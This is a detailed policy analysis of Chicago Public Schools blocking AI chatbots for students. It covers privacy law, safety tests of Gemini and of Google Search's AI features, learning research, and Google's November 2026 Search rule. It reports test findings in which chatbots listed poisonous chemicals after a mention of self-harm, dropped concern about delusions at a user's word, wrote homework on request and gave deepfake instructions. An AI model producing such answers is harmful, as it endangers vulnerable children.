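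The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998 requires companies to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information online from a child under 13. Federal regulators have long let schools consent for parents when the company uses the data only for education. COPPA matters a great deal for elementary schools, but it would hardly have affected the plan to give Gemini to high school students.

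CPS requires AI companies to promise not to store users' conversations, which seems to conflict with how Gemini works in schools. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), a test of the school version, found that Google keeps chat transcripts in a system called Vault, where district administrators can read them. CPS may mean that Google can't keep the conversations for its own purposes.

Parents have been asking how much student data CPS shares with Google, and Eng reported in August that IFPS members would keep pressing the district about it. The published agreement should provide part of the answer, because SOPPA doesn't allow the district to redact the list of data types.

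The lack of an agreement can't explain why CPS keeps Gemini from students, because employees are already allowed to enter student records into it. Common Sense Media rated Gemini's handling of data "Low Risk," its best mark in any category, and found that Google doesn't use student data for advertising or to train its models. Denver's school district blocked ChatGPT but let students use Gemini. In a January 2026 letter, the district's chief information officer wrote that Gemini "follows all of our safety and privacy rules" (Charles, 2026).

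Privacy is a stronger reason for blocking ChatGPT and Claude. CPS approves their underlying models only inside Microsoft's Copilot, and no district contract would cover a student who used the ChatGPT or Claude website. Illinois's student privacy law, SOPPA, might not protect the student either, because a chatbot made for the general public probably doesn't count as a school product.

Another privacy argument against Gemini applies even with a contract in place. Students may tell a chatbot about an illness or a fight at home that they would never mention in a history essay. The agreement limits what Google can do with the conversation, but the student has still disclosed the information, and an administrator could later read it. CPS doesn't seem to have made this argument.

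### The companies' age limits

Some students couldn't use these products even if Chicago Public Schools (CPS) allowed them. CPS is the source for the limits below, except for Copilot's, which come from Education Week.

| Product | Under 13 | Ages 13 to 17 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Not allowed | With a parent's consent |
| Claude | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Gemini, school version | With a parent's consent | With a parent's consent |
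| Copilot, school version | Not allowed | If the district turns it on |
| Perplexity | Not allowed | With a parent's consent |

Anthropic's minimum age of 18 is enough to explain the block on Claude, except for the few high school students who are already 18. Age limits don't explain the block on Gemini for any student, or the block on ChatGPT for most high school students.

Age limits are also a poor guide to how safe a product is. Of the three chatbots CPS names, Claude is the one minors can't use, yet it has the best rating from the Youth AI Safety Institute, the part of Common Sense Media that tests AI products. The institute rates Claude "Moderate Risk" and the school version of Gemini "High Risk." It also rates ChatGPT 5 "High Risk," in a different set of ratings.

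### The safety test of Gemini for schools

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, published its test of the school version of Gemini on January 9, 2026. Testers posed as students, sometimes using accounts set to under 18, and asked about schoolwork and personal problems and made risky requests. They also used it as a teacher would. They concluded that it was essentially the consumer version of Gemini with features added to comply with school privacy laws.

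The most serious problems were in conversations about mental health. Common Sense Media tested 13 topics, including depression, eating disorders and psychosis. Gemini often identified distress when a student stated it clearly in a short conversation, but it could miss distress when the signs came up gradually. In one test it identified signs of delusions, then stopped treating them as a problem when the tester said nothing was wrong. In another it described possible symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder as intuition and confidence.

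Gemini also sometimes gave a warning and then undermined it. After a tester mentioned self-harm, Gemini's first reply was appropriate, but its next listed poisonous household chemicals. It warned another tester about staying up all night and then suggested ways to use caffeine.

Another problem was that the AI doesn't distinguish among students under 18. Administrators can mark a group of students as under or over 18, but a kindergartner and a high school junior would receive the same answer. The answers were at an 11th-grade reading level on average, and some gave sexual details or advice about getting alcohol.

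A district that turns Gemini on can't switch off conversations about mental health, which students can have at any hour. Administrators can look up old transcripts, but teachers can't, and nobody gets an alert when a conversation becomes worrying. These limits support Chicago's complaint about guardrails fairly directly.

CPS doesn't explain what it means by "equitable use," but some of the test results are relevant. Gemini handled obvious stereotypes well, but when a tester asked for fifth-grade fractions problems with an African setting, it set every one in a village. Common Sense Media rated the product "Moderate Risk" for fairness, a milder criticism than the one about safety.

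The testers also found strengths. Gemini consistently told students that it was a computer, refused romantic role-play and ended some conversations it classified as unsafe. It was generally accurate on common topics in math and science.

Three limitations make the overall rating less reliable. Common Sense Media describes many failures with words like "sometimes" and doesn't give failure rates, so a reader can't tell whether Gemini mishandled one conversation in three or one in a hundred. The testers were also looking for problems. And the test was 11 months old by December 2026, a long time for a product that Google keeps changing.

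The institute's funders include makers of some of the products it tests, though it says they have no control over its results. On the date of the Gemini test, Common Sense Media announced a joint effort on youth AI safety with OpenAI, one of Google's main competitors. But ChatGPT's poor rating makes it harder to argue that the group favors its partners.

Google doesn't seem to have responded publicly to the January test. It did dispute the institute's later test of AI in Search, in a statement to Android Authority (2026).

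Common Sense Media's advice is close to what CPS does, but less strict for teenagers. It recommends no AI before age 6, direct supervision from 6 to 12, and independent use from 13 only with clear rules, teaching and regular check-ins. It also concluded that teacher use of the school version of Gemini "makes more sense" for now.

CPS encourages staff to use Gemini for paperwork, but in the tests, Gemini drafted special education plans and notices of students' removal from school without the information it needed. It also assigned grades that didn't match the teacher's criteria.

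### What the research shows about learning

One of the district's concerns is that students will let software do their thinking. Researchers have studied this a good deal, but mostly with college students. Stanford's AI Hub for Education published a broad survey of the evidence, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), by Walker, Fesler and colleagues. Schwartz reported in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) that some uses looked more promising than others, but almost all came with caveats.

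By the end of June 2026, the Stanford group had collected 1,686 papers. Only 52 provided strong evidence of cause and effect, usually by randomly assigning people to use AI or go without it. Of these, 42 studied AI that students use. Five of the newly added student studies took place in American K-12 schools, and the group's previous review had none. Most of the 1,686 papers haven't been peer reviewed. The group used one of Google's Gemini models for the first round of screening, so the collection may be missing some good studies.

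Walker and colleagues concluded that students are more likely to learn when AI explains material or guides their practice than when it does the work for them. Neither use helped consistently.

An experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with about 1,000 high school students in Türkiye showed the danger of letting AI do the work. The students practiced math in four 90-minute sessions. Those with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 did better during practice than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that no one could use AI for. A version that gave hints based on teachers' guidance and withheld the answers largely prevented this harm.

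Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) analyzed 3.2 million interactions with ALEKS, an online math program that American students use from fifth grade through college. Some problems were easy to paste into a chatbot, while others used graphs and were harder to enter. After ChatGPT came out, older students spent less time on the easy-to-paste problems when unsupervised. On supervised questions, their odds of answering that type correctly fell by about 25% compared with the graph problems, which would take a student from 80% correct to about 75%. The study wasn't randomized, but because students worked without an experimenter present, it probably reflects ordinary homework better than a short experiment does.

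The best result for AI that explains comes from Sierra Leone, where Google helped run a trial with 1,423 students in grades 7 and 8. For eight weeks, teachers used Gemini's Guided Learning in half their math lessons. Students worked in pairs toward goals the teacher had set and discussed the work as a class. Their scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations more than those of students in ordinary lessons, enough to move the median student to about the 60th percentile.

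This evidence supports using AI in a carefully planned lesson. Students using Gemini alone at home might get much less from it, particularly since Common Sense Media's testers could easily leave Guided Learning and found that it would write whole essays even when they stayed in it. The lessons in Sierra Leone would still break the CPS rule, because the students used Gemini themselves.

In a larger American trial, Oreopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied 6,997 students in grades 6 to 8 at 20 schools, who practiced math with or without an AI tutor that offered hints and explanations. The tutor slowed down the students who used it, so they finished fewer questions, and they did no better overall on a later test. It helped with one practiced item when students had to get three answers in a row right before moving on. The students in this trial resemble CPS students much more than those in Sierra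 Leone do, so I would be cautious about promising Chicago parents the gains seen in Sierra Leone.

Students with access to AI tools may still use them little. In two trials of AI tutoring described in *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free*, 40% to 47% of students never opened the program, and the others averaged two to five minutes a week.

Overall tallies of the research are more favorable to AI. In *The education of an AI skeptic*, the Harvard economist Deming (2026) counted 49 broadly positive studies out of 75, with 16 mixed or null and 10 negative. To check whether researchers had withheld unfavorable results, Deming looked at 14 studies with publicly registered plans and found about the same share of positive findings. But a count like this gives a small study of adults the same weight as a trial in 20 middle schools.

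Other summaries also have problems. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reported on an audit of studies that pool earlier research on AI in education. All the studies were favorable, and the audit found serious flaws in them. By contrast, a January 2026 Brookings Institution report concluded that AI's potential harms to young people currently outweigh its benefits. Penuel (2026), in *NEPC Review*, objected that the report didn't weigh the evidence systematically.

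The research supports the district's worry about students using general chatbots without guidance, but it gives much less support to a rule that treats a supervised math lesson the same as a chatbot that writes essays. The CPS rule is also the same for a second-grader and a high school senior, while Langreo (2026), in *Harvard Taps 5,000 Studies to Show How AI Helps or Hinders Learning*, reported that AI's effects can differ with a child's age and the skill involved.

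One study also raises questions about AI for teachers, which CPS allows. Sungu and colleagues (2026) gave a teaching chatbot to some of 193 teachers in Türkiye, whose classes included 2,816 students. After a semester, students whose teachers had the chatbot were less motivated and less confident, although nobody had told them about it. Average exam scores didn't change overall, but they fell among students of lower-performing teachers. The teachers had mostly used the chatbot to produce class materials and barely revised them. The CPS instruction to treat AI output as a rough draft is therefore sensible, if teachers have time to follow it.

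Researchers have studied the socioemotional risks far less. Walker and colleagues found a few short studies of apps designed to support college students' well-being, which showed some benefits but no significant improvement in depression or anxiety. They found little research on how ordinary use of AI for schoolwork affects children emotionally. For now, the district's concern rests mostly on product tests such as Common Sense Media's, which show how a chatbot can respond but don't measure the effects on students.

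### The case for giving students access

Two former heads of CPS have criticized broad bans. Janice Jackson said in Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* that technology has "a lot of benefits" for students with special needs and those learning English. She was responding to the restrictions in New York and Los Angeles, and said it was too early to judge the quality of each policy.

CPS teachers can still provide some of this help. A teacher can use Gemini to simplify a science text or translate the instructions into Spanish before class. But a student who gets stuck on a paragraph can't privately ask the chatbot to explain it again. That could be a real loss for a child who is embarrassed to ask in front of the class. The Stanford review offers little evidence on which students benefit most, so it doesn't show how large the loss is.

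The second former chief, Jean-Claude Brizard, now runs Digital Promise, a nonprofit concerned with technology and equity. He told Education Week (2026) that New York's ban on AI before high school was unfair because children from middle- and upper-income families would have access to it anyway. The argument applies with some force to Chicago, where most students are economically disadvantaged.

Free chatbots weaken this argument somewhat, since many poorer teenagers can use one on a phone. But they may be less likely to have a paid version, a quiet place to use it, or a parent who can show them how to check its answers. A school could teach them to check answers, but giving everyone the same tool might not close the gap. In Sierra Leone, students who were already stronger in math gained more from Guided Learning.

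New York restricts AI for younger children but plans to teach every high school student to use it responsibly, partly to prepare them for "a workplace that is increasingly AI-driven," according to New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*. CPS teaches students about AI through demonstrations and lessons without computers. These lessons can explain why a chatbot makes mistakes, but they give students little practice in catching them. The case for practice is strongest for juniors and seniors, who may soon have jobs where they are expected to use AI. A nine-year-old seems to have little need for this practice, especially since today's products will have changed by the time that child starts work.

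### What a block at school can change

Many students will use chatbots whatever CPS does. Intelligibberish's *AI in Education* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 American teenagers in which 64% used chatbots and 54% used them for schoolwork. CPS acknowledges in its playbook that many students may have access at home. The chatbots available there may be no safer. Common Sense Media's *Google’s Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025) rated the consumer versions of Gemini for children and teenagers "High Risk" as well.

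The block does more for some students than others. Student accounts work at home, so turning on Gemini would have made a chatbot available on school Chromebooks at all hours. Keeping it off makes a real difference to a 10-year-old who has no phone and uses only a school laptop. A 16-year-old with a phone and mobile data loses some convenience but can still ask ChatGPT for an essay or talk to it about depression at any hour.

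The block protects learning mainly when students work in class on school devices, and does less for homework. Deming describes a Brown University course where students averaged 96% on a take-home exam that banned AI, then 49% on a supervised final. Deming argues that bans nobody can enforce are unfair to honest students, who see classmates getting ahead by cheating. CPS can enforce its rule in a classroom, but its teachers face much the same problem with essays written at home. Having students write more in class would help whether or not the district blocked Gemini.

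A block also limits the district's responsibility. Common Sense Media warns that a school could face legal and ethical consequences if a chatbot it provided mishandled a student's mental health crisis. That is a reasonable concern, even if the student could have had the same conversation on a phone.

None of the 52 studies in the Stanford review tested a district-wide block, so the effect of such a block on students' AI use and learning is largely unknown. If CPS turns on Gemini at a few high schools, it could compare them with similar schools that are still waiting for access. It would need to test students without letting them use AI and ask what they use at home, since a student without Gemini at school may already be using ChatGPT every evening.

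## Why blocking chatbots left AI in Google Search

Chicago Public Schools (CPS) can block ChatGPT and Claude by their web addresses and turn off Gemini in the Google Admin console. These steps don't remove AI Overviews or AI Mode, because both are part of Google Search, which the district wants students to have for ordinary research.

An AI Overview appears on the same page as the links below it, so blocking that page's address removes both. AI Mode has its own address, google.com/ai, but Google also puts a button for it in Search and in its phone app.

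### How AI reached students' search results

Google added AI Overviews to Search in the United States in 2024. In March 2025 it opened them to teenagers and people who hadn't signed in, according to Barry Schwartz's *Google begins testing AI Mode while rolling out Gemini 2.0 AI Overviews*. AI Mode became available nationwide that June, also without requiring a login, according to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Mode finally rolling out to all users in the U.S.* In July Google was extending it to Workspace accounts, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Says AI Mode Rolling Out To Workspace Accounts* (2025).

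Students normally have to open AI Mode themselves. Google made that easier in May 2026 by adding an "Ask Anything" box at the bottom of every AI Overview. Typing a follow-up question there opens AI Mode, according to Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026), a safety test of both features. Attaching a photo or file to any search also opens it, so a student who uploads a picture of a worksheet gets a chatbot's answer without choosing to use AI Mode.

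### Google's controls before November 2026

The "Search and Assistant" switch in the Admin console was a privacy control and didn't turn off Search. Google's *Turn Search and Assistant on or off for users* explained that people whose switch was off could still use some Search features, "including Lens and AI Overviews." (Lens searches from a picture.) Google would treat them much as if they had signed out, and wouldn't use information from their accounts or save any to them.

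Before March 2025, people had to sign in to see AI Overviews, so treating students as signed out probably hid the summaries from them. When Google dropped that requirement, a district could have lost this protection without changing any settings.

Turning the switch off could also weaken SafeSearch, which filters out most explicit results. SafeSearch is on by default for students under 18 who are signed in to Search. For signed-out users, district staff would have to apply a separate setting in Google's Chrome browser.

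The console's age setting didn't remove the AI either. Google treats everyone at an elementary or high school as under 18 unless staff mark them as adults. In August 2026 these students couldn't use Search Labs, Google's program for trying experimental features, but they could see AI Overviews. AI Mode wasn't on Google's list of restrictions for them.

The admin console had no separate control for AI Mode. In *Feature Request*, a post on a Google developer forum, an administrator who had already blocked the Gemini app complained that users could reach the same kind of chatbot through the AI Mode button. The reply confirmed that no such control existed and suggested filing a formal request.

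Neither the April nor the June 2026 version of Google's help page stated a minimum age for the ordinary AI Mode. Google reserved some extra features for adults, including advanced image generation and personalized answers. Google's *"AI Mode" in Search Labs* set a minimum age of 13 and excluded school accounts, but only for an experiment that offered new features early.

Chrome gave administrators partial control over AI Mode. Version 143 added AI Mode shortcuts to the address bar and new tab page on Mac and Windows computers, and Google let administrators turn them off. YakovVoloch (2026), in *Removing completely the Use AI mode from Google search widget*, described turning these shortcuts off and still finding AI Mode in the search bar on Google.com. Another forum member replied that the settings seemed to be working as intended.

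Google changed Search several times during 2026 without giving schools a way to turn off the AI in Search. In November it began introducing history settings for school accounts. The saved history can include a student's searches, the AI's responses and uploaded files, according to Google's *History and Personalization in Search services for Workspace for Education users*. A district can stop Google from saving Search history by turning off Search and Assistant, and a separate setting blocks personalized recommendations for students under 18, but neither removes the AI answers. Google says it doesn't use this history to train generative AI models.

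### One homework question under each setting

Suppose the ninth-grader studying the Great Chicago Fire has to write a paragraph on why it spread so quickly. CPS has turned off Gemini, so the student can't open it with a school login and types the question into Google Search. An AI Overview lists the causes. In the box underneath, the student types "write this as a paragraph for my history class," and AI Mode opens and writes the paragraph.

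The table shows what the student would probably see if district staff tried Google's other controls, based on how Google and Common Sense Media described them before November.

| Setting | What the student sees |
|---|---|
| Account marked as under 18 | An AI Overview and a way into AI Mode, with explicit results filtered out |
| Search and Assistant off | Much the same page, but Google doesn't save the search to the account |
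| AI Mode off in Chrome | No AI Mode shortcut in the address bar or on a new tab, but the AI Overview and the AI Mode button remain on Google's own page |
| google.com blocked | No Google results at all |

Students can also turn off the AI responses themselves. Eng reported that adding "-ai" to a search removes them for that search only. An option in Google's advanced settings shows only web links, according to Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026). Both methods depend on the student choosing to use them, and a student may want the AI response.

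Of these settings, only blocking google.com would reliably keep students from reaching the AI, but they would lose the search links too. Staff would have to write the block carefully, because a rule covering every address ending in google.com would also block Docs and Classroom.

There is little direct evidence of what CPS students saw. The filmmaker behind *Screenagers*, a documentary series about children and technology, reported that students at every school visited for a new film said they had AI Mode on their school devices.

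### The safety test of AI in Search

Common Sense Media tested AI Overviews and AI Mode from May 19 to July 1, 2026. Its Youth AI Safety Institute had already tested the school version of Gemini. Researchers used accounts set up for an 11-year-old, with a parent account managing the settings, and for a 15-year-old without active supervision. All the accounts had SafeSearch on. The researchers ran 2,624 prompts covering homework, mental health, factual accuracy, bias and other subjects, and checked more than 2,100 of the sources Google cited. They found no meaningful difference between the results for the two ages and combined them.

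For the homework test, they uploaded 180 assignments, half of them math problem sets and half essays. For every one, AI Mode produced complete work that a student could hand in. In one case it put the answers to a set of geometry problems in a table, then offered to write out the full steps. In *Scathing Analysis Concludes Google Search’s AI Tools Are Bad for Kids*, Klein (2026) quoted Torney of the institute as saying that AI Mode showed none of the reluctance that Google's Gemini apps sometimes show.

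The test may have used fewer than 180 different assignments, because Common Sense Media added up its prompt counts across accounts and features. It also measured whether the work was complete, so some answers may have been wrong. Still, a result of 100% leaves little doubt that AI Mode will do homework when a student asks.

Common Sense Media also tested five categories of severe harm, which it calls "Red Lines":

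- suicide and self-harm
- sexual exploitation, including deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of a person)
- beliefs that reflect a loss of contact with reality
- disordered eating
- dangerous substances

Google's AI failed in all five. For mental health, the researchers judged 214 prompts per feature serious enough to need a crisis hotline or medical referral. They required a response rate of at least 95%, based partly on how well human crisis lines perform. The table gives the share of these prompts for which each feature provided a referral, overall and for some topics.

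| Topic | AI Overviews | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| All serious prompts | 58% | 77% |
| Signs of psychosis | 47% | 89% |
| Eating disorders | 38% | 65% |
| Substance use | 63% | 77% |

AI Mode did much better on suicidal thoughts, providing a referral in 96% of cases, just above the threshold. AI Overviews caught 71% of explicit statements and about half of indirect ones, and Common Sense Media failed Google in this category because of those results. This is a problem for schools because students see AI Overviews without choosing to. Both features gave instructions for making deepfakes after a series of related searches, and did so more consistently when the tester called it a school project.

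The results were better on ordinary factual questions with known answers, which AI Mode answered correctly 90% to 100% of the time and AI Overviews 85% to 90%. But AI Overviews rejected false premises only about half the time, and in one case described a Supreme Court ruling that didn't exist. When the researchers repeated the same history question, the answers differed in important ways 43% of the time, so a teacher who tries a search before class can't be sure what students will read.

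Common Sense Media gave both features its worst rating, "Unacceptable Risk." It doesn't average scores across areas, so good accuracy can't make up for failures that could endanger a child. The rating also reflects that nobody can turn the AI off, so a switch for schools might have improved it even if the answers had stayed the same.

### Google's response and the limits of the test

Common Sense Media gave Google a draft before publication and corrected factual errors where it agreed with Google. Google said it had made changes to address some of the prompts, but the researchers didn't check the changes before publishing. Google also removed many of the test accounts for breaking its content policy, so it had some way to detect unsafe use that the tables don't show.

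Google publicly disputed the findings. It told Klein that it couldn't replicate many of the results and that its own tests produced better answers. A spokesperson called the prompts "ambiguous and contrived" and said they didn't reflect how people use Search. Google also argued that wrongly assuming a person is in crisis could be harmful.

This criticism is partly fair for the mental health results, which depend on the researchers' judgment about which prompts were serious. One prompt used a slang term for a suicide note that many adults wouldn't recognize. But others were plain, such as "I see things that aren't really there," and a student uploading a worksheet is a realistic test. Google's failure to reproduce individual answers is also weak evidence, since the same search often returns different ones. Google could answer the criticism better by publishing its own failure rates for children,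 as Common Sense Media has asked.

The institute's industry funding includes money from Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, as Axios reported.

A more important limitation for Chicago is that the researchers used family accounts, not school accounts. All the accounts were based in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Google adjusts results to a user's location. I expect the homework result to hold on a school account with access to AI Mode, because Google described no homework restriction for such accounts. The crisis results are less certain to hold, especially after Google's changes.

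### What the gap meant for CPS

The exception left CPS students with the AI in Google Search, which Common Sense Media rated one step worse than the school version of Gemini that the district had blocked. The ratings partly reflect schools' ability to turn Gemini off, so they don't compare the answers alone. But Common Sense Media also found that Gemini directs users to human help after they disclose a crisis, which the AI in Search didn't do consistently.

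The gap also makes it hard to take literally the district's statement that students have no "direct access" to generative AI at school. A student who can open AI Mode can ask it for an essay, which is much the same access CPS meant to prevent by blocking chatbots. Even if only AI Overviews appeared, students would still be reading AI-written answers without a teacher choosing the question or checking the reply.

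Before November, CPS could have blocked Google Search entirely. Common Sense Media recommended this for elementary schools, where children could use databases and other sources chosen by librarians. Blocking Search would do more harm in high schools, where students research a wider range of subjects. CPS kept Search, and Kelleher reported that the district was preparing its filters in early December.

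Until those filters work, the district's rules on schoolwork are hard to apply to an ordinary search. A student who looks up the Great Chicago Fire and copies a sentence from the top of the page may break the rules on getting permission and citing AI without meaning to use AI.

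## Google's November 2026 rule for schools that turn AI off

On November 3, 2026, Google announced that it would turn off Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Google Search for students unless their schools chose to have them. Chris Phillips, Google's vice president and general manager for education, explained the change in *Designing responsible AI for learning* (2026). *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes the main passage, in which Phillips wrote that the products would be "entirely off for K-12 student accounts until school administrators explicitly turn them on."

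For the Gemini products, the new default was a concession to critics. In August Google had turned on Gemini in Classroom by default for students of all ages, and now it is off by default. Jodi Carreon, who runs the parent group Schools Beyond Screens, was excited when she first read that schools could turn off AI for students, according to NPR's *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?* (2026).

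Google Search includes AI Overviews and AI Mode, which administrators can't remove, so a school that wants no Google AI at all has to leave Search off.

### When the change takes effect

Google has not announced an exact date. *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company told The New York Times it expected to make the change in early 2027 and otherwise promised only to give schools more details in the coming months. LA School Report's *New AI ‘Ultimatum’ Sparks Concern Over Google’s Power in California Schools* (2026) gives the month as January, which may be right but is more precise than anything Google has put in writing.

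Google kept the rule through November, despite criticism from New York City's mayor and a US senator. Late that month, districts were still asking for a permanent way to avoid the AI, according to *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey, 2026). On December 1, *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* (Merod, 2026) still described the choice as Search with AI or no Search.

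Read literally, Google's wording also applies the new default to districts whose students already use Search. Until now, Search has worked on student accounts without approval. If a district overlooks Google's instructions, all its students could lose access to Search. Google says it will give schools time to prepare.

In Chicago, the decision could come as the newly elected school board takes office in mid-January. Staff can choose the settings without a board vote but may not want to make such a visible decision in the new members' first weeks.

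### What a school must accept to keep Search

News reports disagreed about what Google would require. ABC News' *Google will cut off search access for students at schools that reject* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that students would lose Search unless their school system also opted in to AI tools. CBS News gave Classroom and Notebook as examples of the tools a school would have to enable. TechSpot's *Google says schools that ban AI will also lose search* (2026) made the strongest claim, that schools would have to "fully embrace" the company's AI services. If that were true, Chicago Public Schools (CPS) could keep Search only by giving students the chatbot it had decided in the spring to withhold.

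Google's own statements don't support this reading. In a post on X the same day, the company said schools can turn off Gemini and Gemini Notebook and still use Search, as LA School Report noted. AI Mode and AI Overviews will remain part of Search. At a virtual briefing the day before, Phillips said a school that isn't comfortable with this and wants AI off has "the choice to not have Search on at all."

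Under the rule, a school that wants to keep Search must accept the AI built into it, but can still refuse Gemini. The rule is therefore narrower than many headlines suggested.

Some of the confusion probably comes from how The New York Times quoted Phillips in a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Google Will Turn Off Search For Schools That Reject AI* (2026). The Times first quotes Phillips as saying, "Search and A.I. are deeply integrated." It then states the condition in its own words, "If a school has banned A.I.," before quoting Phillips again on the result, which is that students "will not have access to search" and will see a message from their school that it isn't available.

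Other outlets copied the quoted words accurately but paraphrased the condition. McNeal (2026), in *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI*, writes "if a school refuses to allow access to AI," and Rojas writes "if a school bans AI tools." A reader could easily take "AI tools" to include Gemini. Phillips's remark at the briefing is better evidence of the rule because he stated the condition in his own words.

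Google also said in its clarification that the change gave schools "more choice, not less," according to *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access* (Rogelberg, 2026). That claim is fair for Gemini, since a school no longer has to notice a new feature and turn it off. The new choice is much less useful for Search, because a district could already keep students off Google Search by blocking its address, and Google still doesn't offer the version without AI that districts have been asking for.

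Schools did not have that option before November either. Under the new rule, they lose the ability to keep Search without deciding what to do about the AI in it.

### The choices open to a district

Search and Gemini have separate switches, so a district can combine the settings in four ways. The table shows what a student would see with each combination on a school account, assuming the district adds no filters of its own.

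| Search | Gemini | What the student sees | Does it fit Chicago's block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | Search results with AI Overviews and AI Mode, plus the Gemini chatbot | No |
| On | Off | Search results with AI Overviews and AI Mode, but no Gemini chatbot | Only partly, because the AI in Search remains |
| Off | On | A message that Search isn't available, but the Gemini chatbot works | No |
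| Off | Off | A message that Search isn't available, and no Gemini chatbot | Yes, but students lose Google Search |

The last row is what a district gets if it does nothing. The third row would be an odd choice, and Google hasn't discussed it, but it is possible because the switches are separate.

Leaving Search on and Gemini off would be closest to what CPS students have now. Many of them would keep reading AI-written answers, since about three-quarters of American teenagers and preteens use or interact with the AI summaries in search results, according to a Common Sense Media survey cited by LA School Report.

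This combination would, however, change the district's responsibility. Today CPS can fairly say that the AI arrived in a search engine its students already used and that Google provided no setting to turn it off. Once the new controls take effect, the technology department will have to turn on a product known to contain a chatbot. That would conflict more openly with the district's rule on direct access, unless CPS can remove the AI some other way.

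Turning both off is the only combination of Google's settings that fully matches the district's rule. Students would lose less than some early coverage implied. Ross (2026) points out in *How Will Google's New AI Search Policy Affect Schools?* that they would keep Google Classroom, Docs, Sheets and Drive. They could also still open other websites. Google announced the change for student accounts, so teachers should be able to keep searching as before. A teacher could still show a class Google results, including the AI Overview, much as CPS now lets teachers demonstrate Gemini.

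A district might not have to choose one combination for everybody. Most of Google's switches work by group, though Google hasn't confirmed that the new Search switch will. If it does, CPS could turn Search off for younger children, who need it less, and keep it on for high school students.

A ninth-grader who tries to look up the Great Chicago Fire would apparently see an on-screen notice from the school that doesn't mention Google's part in the decision. Many families would then presumably complain to the principal.

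### Guided Learning in Search

To address worries about homework, Google is bringing Guided Learning, the step-by-step tutoring it added to Gemini in August 2025, to Search on student accounts. In the announcement that Schwartz quotes, Google says that a student who pastes in a complex physics problem or asks for help writing a book report, for example, would see prompts that help them work through the task "without going directly to the answer."

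Google planned to start with a pilot in selected American schools later in November, collect teachers' comments and expand to other districts in the following months. The project is separate from Guided Learning in Google Classroom, which Google began releasing worldwide immediately, but only to schools that had already enabled Gemini. CPS students won't get the Classroom version while the district keeps Gemini off.

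Guided Learning will be the default in the school version of Search, according to LA School Report. Ross describes two settings for districts that turn Search on. One would include AI Overviews and open-ended AI chat, and the other would replace the open-ended chat with Guided Learning. Ross bases this on news reports and advises schools to confirm it before making plans. Students would be using generative AI under either setting.

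The effect of this change will depend on how well Google recognizes homework. The new behavior begins when Google's systems "understand a student is looking for certain types of homework help." If a student types "write a paragraph on why the Great Chicago Fire spread so quickly," the purpose is fairly obvious, and Search might respond with a question about the weather that summer. But "why did the Great Chicago Fire spread so fast" looks like a search any adult might make, so an AI Overview might list the causes, which the student could copy.

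Students will also try to get around it, as Common Sense Media's testers easily did in the school version of Gemini. Google may have fixed this for Search. One way to check is to repeat the group's homework test of AI Mode, this time with student accounts in the pilot.

Google cites two experiments to support the rollout, one of which is the trial of math lessons in Sierra Leone. In its summary, Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, equates the extra gain of 0.258 standard deviations with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress, Rojas reported. That implies students normally gain only about 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations a year. This is slow progress, so Chicago parents shouldn't expect an extra year of math from eight weeks of Guided Learning.

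The other experiment involved more than 300 University of Tokyo students, who studied statistics for half a day. Test scores rose by 5.3 percentage points among students who used standard online resources and by 8.1 points among those who also had Guided Learning. This experiment is closer to the question about Search because it compares ordinary online study with the same study plus a tutor. But the extra gain was only 2.8 points, the students attended one of Japan's most selective universities, and Google had not published the full report when it briefed journalists.

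Students in neither trial came across Guided Learning while using a search engine. A student searching alone at 10 p.m. with an essay due the next day may have much less patience for a series of questions.

Guided Learning also does little to address the district's concern about social and emotional risks. A student who asks Search about self-harm or an eating disorder isn't looking for homework help, so the feature would probably never start.

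Google may require CPS to decide on Search in early 2027, while the student version is still spreading beyond the pilot schools. The district could have to choose before its own teachers have tried it.

### Google's reason for tying Search to AI

Phillips explained that Search and AI are deeply integrated. The Times added that AI features are now a standard part of Google's public search engine. Google seems to regard Search without AI as an older version that it no longer wants to offer.

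This is only partly convincing as a technical claim. Ross notes that deep integration doesn't prove Google couldn't offer a version without generative AI. Google already lets users hide the AI responses, for instance by choosing to see only web links. According to Merod, Los Angeles has used another company's app to block AI Overviews.

AI may also help Google interpret a search or rank the results, and those uses would be much harder to remove. But the districts that object mainly ask Google to hide AI-written answers from students. Google can already do this for one search at a time, so it could very likely do it for a whole school. Building the control and keeping it working through each redesign of Search would cost money, but Google seems large enough to afford it.

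### What critics think the motive is

The most specific theory comes from Tracy Pizzo, who worked at Google for more than a decade, largely on education and ethical standards for AI. She suggested to NPR that Google was protecting a recent court victory. The homework-help company Chegg and the publisher Penske Media had sued Google under antitrust laws, arguing that AI Overviews harmed their businesses. To win, they had to show that AI Overviews was a separate product from Search. According to Pizzo, the judge decided that the two were one integrated product and dismissed the lawsuits.

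Pizzo argued that an off switch for schools would be evidence that Google can separate them after all. The timing fits this argument, since news of the dismissals came on October 1, about a month before the announcement. Phillips's word "integrated" also matches Pizzo's account of the ruling. Google's lawyers would have an obvious reason to prefer that word if the publishers appealed or others sued.

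But Pizzo left Google in 2022 and presented this as a theory, not as something former colleagues had revealed. The antitrust experts NPR consulted weren't entirely convinced, but they didn't rule it out. Google didn't answer NPR's questions about a connection. A plaintiff also wouldn't need a switch for schools to show that Search works without AI Overviews, because anyone can already choose to see only web links. A switch that Google designed and advertised might be more persuasive in court, but it would add to evidence that already exists.

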